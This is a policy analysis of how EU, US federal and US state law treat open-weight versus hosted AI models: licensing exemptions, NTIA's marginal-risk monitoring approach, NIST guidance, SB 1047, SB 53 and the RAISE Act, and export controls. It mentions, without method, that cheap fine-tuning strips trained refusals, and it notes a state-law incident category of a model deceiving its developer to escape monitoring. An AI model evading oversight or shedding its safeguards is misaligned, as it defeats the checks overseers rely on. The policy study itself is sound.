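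Crossing the threshold changes more for an open-weight developer than for a host, which already has technical documentation and, if it is outside the EU, a representative. An open-weight developer may have neither, and has to arrange both while taking on the duties for systemic risk.

### What counts as free and open-source

The Act describes a "free and open-source" model in several places, and the descriptions differ slightly. Kazeeva reads Recital 102 as letting a model qualify through either the information its developer publishes or the rights its licence grants, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) as requiring both. The articles should prevail because they are the binding part of the law.

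Even the stricter version requires less than many open-source developers do. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Act's exemption requires neither. Kazeeva warns that this rewards "openish" models, whose developers benefit from the open-source label while withholding much of what outsiders need to study them. inno3's *Open Source and AI* also describes the Act's interpretation of open source as narrow.

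Cerqueira Da Costa makes a related complaint about "open-washing", in which companies present open-weight models as open source to gain the exemption. The article reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data. It wrongly treats this as a gap with the Act's definition, since the exemption does not depend on disclosing data. The 12% figure is more relevant to the separate duty to publish a training summary, which developers have until August 2027 to meet for models released before August 2025. Cerqueira Da Costa's stronger point is that developers decide for themselves whether their models qualify, and the AI Office may lack the means to check.

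The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow the exemption mainly through conditions on licensing and monetisation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let people obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. Moonshot AI's terms for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because they require a separate agreement from some high-revenue firms. Moonshot would then have the same documentation duties as a host.

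The guidelines allow some safety measures. A developer may verify users before they download a model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. A model released through the kind of verified-access programme Özcan and colleagues propose could therefore keep the exemption if the programme were open to anyone who passed a fair identity check. The exemption would be harder to keep if the programme admitted only approved researchers, because the guidelines define access as a right of anyone interested.

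A model does not qualify for the exemption if its developer charges commercial users, requires people to buy support to use it, or offers it only on the developer's own platform and charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer does so only to keep the model secure. The developer may sell optional services if the model remains free to obtain and use. A company could probably sell hosted access to its open model and keep the exemption, even if most customers used the hosted version.

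These rules address the complaint about restrictive licences better than the one about secrecy, because a developer can still withhold its training code and most details of its data. Withholding them affects the meaning of "open source" more than the risks of release, which depend mainly on the weights. But without full details of the data, some checks are harder, such as finding out whether the developer removed dangerous material before training.

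### Responsibility for modified models

The Act does not say how much a company must change someone else's model to become a provider itself. The guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing operations that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

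For the Canadian company's largest model, that means more than 10^25 additional operations. Anyone who reaches that level has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for a systemic-risk model. For an ordinary model, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of the required computing power, so someone could do it without becoming a provider. The guidelines justify the threshold on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones. If so, it should consider the removal of refusals in its risk assessment, and for an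 open-weight model it needs to do so before publishing the weights.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer chooses the training data but the host keeps the weights, so it can be unclear which of them modified the model. The guidelines leave this to be decided case by case, but say that control of the weights may be an important factor. A host may therefore remain responsible for changes its customers make.

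## 2024: the NTIA report on widely available model weights

The EU settled its treatment of open models in law, while the United States began with a report. Executive Order 14110 called for the report from the Commerce Department, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, wrote it. In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. Under this advice, the government would have to show that a class of weights was too dangerous to publish, and developers would not have to show that their weights were safe.

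### The consultation and its scope

NTIA opened a public consultation on 26 February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. It received 332 comments and held two public events. On 30 July, it published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

The executive order limited the subject to "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons or by automating cyberattacks. NTIA put the lower limit at 10 billion parameters and acknowledged that this was a poor guide to danger. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. People were also using open image generators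 far below the limit to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. The definition therefore left out many open models that people were already using to cause harm.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter, which compares the government's options, begins with restrictions. The government could ban the publication of some weights, control their export, require staged release, or review licences before publication. These measures would make it harder for criminals and hostile states to adapt powerful models, but they would also hamper outside safety research and might drive investment to countries with looser rules. The risk would remain if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code.

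A second option was to monitor open models and build the capacity to respond. The government would gain time to hire experts and could aim any later rules at specific risks. The drawbacks were the cost to the government, the disclosure burden on companies, especially small ones, and the chance of spending a lot without reducing the risk much.

The third option was to accept open release or promote it, for example through subsidies or government purchasing. This would burden developers least and help small firms and academics. But the government would learn less about emerging dangers, and a model that created new biological or cyber threats could reach anyone from a foreign state to an amateur.

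NTIA chose monitoring, though one commenter, Anthony Barrett, had proposed a stricter rule. Developers would first offer a model through restricted access and publish the weights only once they were confident enough in their risk management. Barrett's proposal resembles Partnership on AI's advice on frontier models, and it would have made the developer responsible for justifying release.

### How to measure marginal risk

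NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk, a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out in February. They argued that a study showing that an open model can help with some harm proves little unless it also considers what people could do without the model. Their framework has six steps, which they applied to sexual images altered without the subject's consent:

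1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The culprits are usually individuals or online groups, and their targets are people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals across them.
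4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, after which people with no expertise can use it. They can also easily get round its safeguards, and there were already real victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. The models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but platforms can act against versions built for this purpose.
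6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, but they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model. Hosting also offered limited protection, because looking for flaws in code is ordinary security work and a host would struggle to tell an attacker from a defender. The low-risk judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. It also came more than two years before GLM-5.2 reached the level of cyber skill that AISI measured in 2026.

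They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed all the steps. They claimed only that none of the six was enough on its own to show an added risk, not that the studies were wrong. Some of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open models and had an interest in the outcome. But the finding on sexual images counts against open release, and the steps do not favour either side.

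Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete method for deciding on a release. It cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Why the evidence was too thin

NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk or benefit as marginal. The risk or benefit had to differ between open and closed models, be greater than that from other technologies, including smaller AI models and search engines, and come from future open models, beyond what already public models contribute. NTIA included the last condition because restrictions work best on weights that have not yet been published.

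Little evidence could meet all three. Most research had examined models already released, which gave a baseline for judging later models but could not measure how much risk they would add. NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, helped more with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing and similar deception might be the largest near-term concern. These findings gave little support for restricting the open models of mid-2024.

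NTIA expected that later models trained on specialised biological data, or better at reasoning through many steps, might pose new risks, and it thought the technology was changing too fast to extrapolate. It therefore declined to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It also recognised that if it waited for the evidence needed to justify a restriction, developers might release the dangerous models first.

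A ban had a similar problem, because it would cut off much of the research that could show whether the ban was necessary. NTIA's answer to both problems was to gather evidence from models whose weights were still private.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter sets out a three-step monitoring cycle. To collect evidence, the government would support research, standardise tests and keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on outside systems, or social, such as how widely people use a model or how easily they can buy dangerous materials.

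NTIA wanted the government to encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. The best candidates were closed models more capable than any advanced open one. NTIA expected open models to reach similar abilities within months or years, so if one of these closed models turned out to be dangerous, officials would have some time to act before an open model caught up.

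NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it in the second step, when officials compare the evidence with the thresholds. The runway for narrow cyber tasks was about four months in 2026, based on AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. That is little time to test a model, agree on a restriction and put it into force. There would be no warning of an ability that appeared first in an open model.

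In the third step, the government would consider acting once a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The strongest measure would be to withhold a model from the public entirely, even as a hosted service. A milder one would allow hosted access but restrict the weights. The government could also require a licence before release or make download sites remove restricted weights. NTIA thought the government might be able to do some of this under export law or might need new legislation, but did not examine the legal authority in detail. Other responses would target another part of the chain instead of the model, for example through controls on laboratory materials or better email filters.

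An appendix to the report works through one case in which AI helps someone in the United States make a weapon. The indicators are how much education a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. In the table below, A means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. B means restricting the materials, and C means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API.

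| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C | B or C |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | B |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | A | A | No action | No action |

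NTIA meant the grid to illustrate the method and did not propose these thresholds for use. The grid shows that policymakers could often restrict materials instead of models. In the bottom row, the law already controls the materials tightly, so if an average adult could still make the weapon, restricting models is the only option left. The grid has no option that restricts open weights alone. Option A covers both forms of release, and option C applies only to hosted models.

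### Who has to prove what

NTIA wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". In the calculation at the start of this report, a release is worthwhile only if its benefit B exceeds the expected harm, p × h × T. Reversing that rule would justify intervention whenever the expected harm exceeded the benefit, but NTIA's test requires the harm to *substantially* outweigh the benefit. If "substantially" meant twice as large, the government would intervene in the example's open release only once the chance of a missed danger passed about 0.8%, rather than 0.4%.

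The effect is larger when nobody can estimate p, which was roughly NTIA's view of future models. If developers must prove safety, a lack of evidence stops the release. Under NTIA's approach, the release goes ahead and the government has to find the evidence.

NTIA did allow for duties on developers. It asked the government to define which dual-use models should undergo testing before their weights became widely available, with public results where possible. That would have been an evidence requirement specific to open release. But the tests would only produce information, and the government would still have to justify stopping a release. For audits, NTIA emphasized closed models, so their developers might have had to supply much of the evidence for decisions about open ones.

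### Many small additions

Counting only marginal risk can change the result a great deal. In the original example, B is 10, the monthly harm h is 100 and the exposure lasts 24 months, so the limit on p is about 0.4%. If similar models already make 95% of that harm possible, the new release adds only 5%, so h falls to 5 and the limit rises to 10/(5 × 24), or about 8%. A developer could then justify the release with much weaker evidence.

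The same discount applies to a hosted launch. With h at 5 and one month of exposure, the expected harm is at most 5, which is below the benefit even if the model is certainly dangerous. The discount makes both forms of release easier to justify but leaves the 24-fold difference in exposure unchanged. Similar models may already supply most of the benefits as well. If the new release adds only 5% of the benefits, B falls to 0.5 and the limit returns to about 0.4%. NTIA's method requires both discounts because it defines marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks.

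One objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small additions can sum to a large one. If 20 developers release models one after another, and each model adds 5 units of monthly harm, together they add 100, as much as the single release in the original example. That release had to meet a limit of 0.4%, but each of the 20 has to meet a limit of only 8%, because each new model is counted in the baseline for the next.

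Defenders of the method can reply that blocking the twentieth model would prevent only that model's share of the harm. This is fair when judging one developer's decision, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total. It would be better to track the total separately, which NTIA's thresholds could do. The grid measures how much education someone needs to cause harm with the help of available models, whichever release made the difference. If twenty releases together lowered that level from a doctorate to a bachelor's degree, the recommended response would change even if no single release looked important.

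The threshold would still have to be low enough to leave the government time to act, because it could not recall the first 19 models. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### NIST's draft guidelines

NTIA's report advised the government. In the same month, NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, which also houses NTIA, published draft guidance for developers through its U.S. AI Safety Institute. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, was voluntary and made developers responsible for justifying a release. It said that they should widen access to a model, whether through an API or by publishing its weights, only once they had adequately managed the risk of misuse. Each developer would decide how much risk it could tolerate.

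The same test applied to open-weight and hosted release, but it would often be harder to meet for an open-weight model. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to consider that publishing weights can severely limit their ability to monitor and respond to misuse. Only a host could count its filters and account bans towards managing the risk. The draft also advised all developers, including hosts, to assess what an attacker could do with direct access to the weights.

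The institute asked the public how the guidance could better reflect differences between forms of release (quoted in TechFreedom, 2024). The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, commented that open source was "an inconvenient afterthought" in the draft and that nine of the draft's 14 example safeguards were fully incompatible with open models. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, thought the draft treated different models too uniformly, and they suggested a marginal-risk framework.

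The Mercatus Center comment also argued that the draft's objective on model theft implied that publishing weights was a failure. This was partly unfair, because the draft called for protection against theft only where necessary to manage misuse. The count of safeguards was a stronger criticism, though it also shows how many protections a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

The institute published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. NIST said in its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that it had put more weight on marginal risk and made the advice more useful and proportionate for open-model developers. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that favours open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

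| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on release | Widen access only when the developer has adequately managed misuse risk | Decide according to the available safeguards and how well they work |
| If the risk remains too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Baseline | Compare the model's help with other tools when assessing impact | The whole document applies to marginal risk |
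| Protecting the weights | Prevent theft where necessary to manage misuse | Prevent unauthorised access, with "if necessary" added to the heading |
| Steps towards open release | Expand the audience gradually | Also consider offering an API before publishing the weights |

The revised draft loosened the release test for both hosted and open models. Its advice on staged release was more specific to open weights. Like Partnership on AI's guidance, the draft did not say how long the period of restricted access should last or what the developer should learn from it before moving to the next stage. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025 but does not appear to have issued a final version.

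### The monitoring plan and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft came out. This ended developers' reporting duty, which NTIA had counted among the government's sources of evidence. NTIA had also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so its plan depended on new staff and expertise. The government does not appear to have published the list of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended. The AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), continued some testing, including evaluations of Chinese open-weight models.

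In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged open-source and open-weight AI. It presented open models as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations with data too sensitive to send to another company. It also made the geopolitical argument that open models could become global standards and the United States should want those models to be American. The plan proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

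The plan continued part of NTIA's earlier approach. NTIA (2024) had announced its recommendations as "embracing openness" and, like the plan, had supported public computing resources for research and left developers free to publish. The main change was that the plan's passage on open models set no thresholds and did not provide for later restrictions. Elsewhere, the plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but it did not make publishing weights depend on the results. It also directed NTIA to bring companies and other groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

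## 2024 to 2026: state laws in California, New York and Illinois

Federal policy left developers free to publish weights, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have banned some releases as too dangerous, whether hosted or open. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that omit the ban but require developers of the largest models to publish information about the models' risks.

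### SB 1047 and other people's versions of a model

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

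These duties applied to any model offered for public or commercial use, whether open-weight or hosted. They affected open release through the bill's treatment of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The release ban applied if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk, even if someone else controlled that derivative. The developer's testing procedure also had to address changes made after training, including the removal of safeguards.

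Suppose a model refuses to help with biological weapons, but fine-tuning costing a few hundred dollars would remove the refusals. A host that offers no fine-tuning could point to its filters and account bans, and would mainly have to worry about theft. An open-weight developer would have needed good grounds to think the model was not unreasonably dangerous even without its refusals. In practice, it would have had to run the kind of malicious fine-tuning test that the Singapore Consensus recommends.

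Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude a copy cheaply fine-tuned to remove refusals. But the duty to test for later modifications had no minimum cost, so a developer could hardly have ignored such copies.

Reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, does not require proof that a product is safe. SB 1047 listed four factors to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison could have made an open-weight developer's protocol look weak beside those of hosts that monitor their users, or normal if several rivals had published the weights of similar models after modest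 testing.

### The amendments and the veto

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They had a strong case against any version that covered downloaded copies, because no open-weight developer could have shut those down. The final text covered only the developer's own training and the copies it controlled, so an open-weight developer would have had to be able to switch off its own servers but not anyone else's.

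Amendments in August 2024 eased other duties. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the bill's campaign site, explains that only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, because an open model might have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. The final text added a computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, just under a third of the main one. The EU's guidelines later used a similar fraction to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

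The exemption helped people who build on open models more than the labs that publish them because, as Consumer Watchdog pointed out, the original model's developer would remain responsible for cheaper modifications. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, as saying that the August amendments built on earlier changes for the open-source community. Investors including Y Combinator had also criticised the bill.

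Wiener's office called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That fairly describes the protocol, but the release ban went further and would have been the hardest part for open-weight developers to satisfy.

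Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). That objection applies equally to hosted and open models. Wiener replied that the companies' voluntary commitments were not enforceable (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

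### Three laws with one definition of "deploy"

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group. Its June 2025 report led to a second bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original version would have prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. She signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

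Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second description is more accurate on form of release, because the three laws define deployment in the same words.

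SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition, so publishing weights clearly counts as deployment in all three states. "Modification" and "copying" describe a download better than a chatbot, whose users can't modify or copy the underlying model.

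Under the California and New York laws, a developer does not deploy a model by giving someone access mainly for "developing or evaluating" it. Illinois adds "researching" to this exception. A lab that offered weights only to approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA in 2023, would therefore have a stronger argument in Illinois that it had not yet deployed the model. If the weights then leaked, as LLaMA's did, the public could get them before the lab had published any report.

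All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would not cover the Canadian company's largest open model from the earlier EU example, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

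| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Due by release, all frontier developers | Report with contact details, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions | Same | Same |
| Also due by release, large developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
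| Standing duties, large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, and file a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it occurred |
| Report an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
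| Independent audit, large developers | None | None | Yearly |

### How much evidence the laws require

The safety framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. The Illinois law does not either. A developer could therefore meet the duty to describe its approach without fine-tuning a model to see what an attacker could do with the weights.

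Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could admit in its published framework that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. This is a fair criticism of the laws' minimum requirements, but the laws also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to run malicious fine-tuning tests before any open release, skipping them breaks the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

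However, a company can change its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material". A company could apparently drop the promised tests on 1 June, publish the weights on 10 June and explain the change on 30 June, when people would already have the weights.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's disclosure and framework duties. A good audit could reveal that a developer skipped its own tests before publishing weights, but it would not judge whether those tests were adequate. It might also come months after the release.

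The laws also set a baseline for marginal risk. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount what is in textbooks or on websites, but not what is available only from other foundation models. This avoids a weakness of NTIA's method, which let the developer of each new open model count earlier models' answers as part of the baseline. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how to count a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by itself.

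### Unequal effects of the same duties

Each law lets a developer publish its report when it releases the model. If outside experts later find a serious flaw in the risk assessment, the developer can withdraw a hosted model but not open weights, so the report is less useful for preventing harm from an open-weight release.

Incident reporting depends even more on the form of release. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or, in New York and Illinois, has reason to believe that one has occurred. An open-weight developer has no usage logs to check, so it may learn of an attack only from the news or the police, if at all.

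*SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft of the California bill, says that developers would face no penalty for missing incidents they could not have known about. The final wording counts the reporting deadline from discovery, which should have the same effect. This is fair to developers, but officials may receive the fewest reports about the models that are hardest to monitor. Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states, which could make up for some of the missing reports.

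Some types of incident hardly apply to open weights. One is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. An open licence usually authorises both access and modification. Another is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the developer does not monitor downloaded copies. The broadest category, harm from a catastrophic risk, covers open and hosted models alike, but only after the harm has happened.

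SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. But it would have covered derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if the developer controlled them. The new laws have no such limit and cover any incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models. An open-weight developer that learns of a catastrophe involving a downloaded copy should therefore report it. It is less clear whether a heavily modified copy still counts as the developer's model.

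The revenue threshold can also favour open-weight labs. An independent lab that gives its model away and earns little from hosting might stay below $500 million. Meta and Alibaba, which have both published weights, easily exceed that because the laws count revenue from their other businesses. If the independent lab's model exceeded 10^26 operations, the lab would still have to publish the basic report, which covers languages and intended uses but not dangerous capabilities. California and New York penalise only large developers for missing reports, so the smaller lab would face little pressure to publish it.

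Open release also makes a few duties broader or longer. The RAISE Act applies to models "operating" even partly in New York. A host could refuse customers there, but an open-weight developer cannot stop New Yorkers from running its model. Illinois requires developers to keep each audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The deployment of a downloadable model has no clear end, so its developer might have to keep the report indefinitely.

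None of the duties apply to copies that people have already downloaded, so developers do not have to recall or update them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the amended RAISE Act. California and Illinois also define a frontier developer by the model it trains. A company that cheaply removed an open model's refusals and offered the result to the public would not have to file a report under these laws.

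Security duties are lighter for open-weight developers, as they are under the EU AI Act, because the part of the framework that deals with theft covers only "unreleased" weights.

### Hosted in March, published in June

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company offers the model as a hosted service in March 2028, when all three laws will be fully in effect, and publishes the same weights in June.

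In March, the company must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments. The assessments might find that the model could give useful help with a biological weapon, but that filters and account checks reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The laws allow the company to rely on those safeguards if its framework also relies on them.

Publishing the weights in June is also deployment, because it makes the model available for copying and modification. But a developer must publish a new report only when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The model is three months old and its weights have not changed. On a plain reading, none of the three states requires a new report, even though the filters and account checks that justified the March launch no longer protect the public.

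A regulator could argue that a model without its filters is a substantially modified version. California and New York define an AI model as a "machine-based system", which might be broad enough to include filters. The argument is difficult, though, because the laws define frontier models by their training, which doesn't include the filters around a model. The laws also leave each developer to explain in its framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The case would be clearer if the company fine-tuned the model again before June or published an earlier version without trained refusals.

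The company's framework may still require a review in June. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and publishing weights counts as deployment. If the framework promises a review before every deployment, the company has to carry one out. But it could review the March results without running new tests, and it would not have to publish the outcome. The ban on misleading statements would matter if the company claimed that its March assessment had shown the open weights to be safe, but it would not require the company to find out whether they were.

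The laws would require one report for both the March launch and the June release. With the figures from the earlier calculation, however, a 5% chance that the tests missed a danger would be low enough to justify the launch but too high to justify the release.

A company that published the weights in March without hosting the model first would have to issue its risk summaries at the same time. Partnership on AI and NIST both suggested offering restricted access before open release, but a company that does so may have to disclose less about the open release.

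SB 1047 would have gone further by barring the company from publishing the weights if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, since its ban covered unmodified copies of a model. The company would have needed to consider the loss of its filters, whatever it had concluded in March. The bill would probably not have required a new compliance statement in June, because it waived the statement for derivatives of a model that already had one.

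New York could close part of the gap without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets its enforcement office, part of the Department of Financial Services, consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could require a new risk summary when a developer first publishes the weights of a hosted model, but it does not appear to have the power to make the developer wait for approval before release.

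## 2025 and 2026: export controls on weights and on hosted access

The state laws let developers release models without prior approval, but under export law the US Commerce Department can require a licence first. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what companies may send abroad and when they need a licence. In January 2025, BIS extended these regulations to the weights of the most powerful closed models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to cut off access to two hosted models. Neither measure restricted open-weight release.

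### Published software and technology

The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, but section 734.7 excludes what is already published. Software counts as published once the public can get it and pass it on freely, for instance from an open website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because a licence requirement can't keep foreigners from reading what is already on the internet.

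Under the exclusion, whether an AI model's weights are controlled depends on how they are released. A company that sends its weights privately to a customer abroad exports them and may need a licence. If it posts the same weights on a public site for anyone to copy and share, they fall outside the regulations. A download restricted to approved researchers, like Meta's first release of LLaMA, would probably not count as published, so this more cautious kind of release could face more control than an unrestricted one.

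### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes controls on advanced chips and on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could usually send them without a licence to a secure facility outside the arms-embargoed countries.

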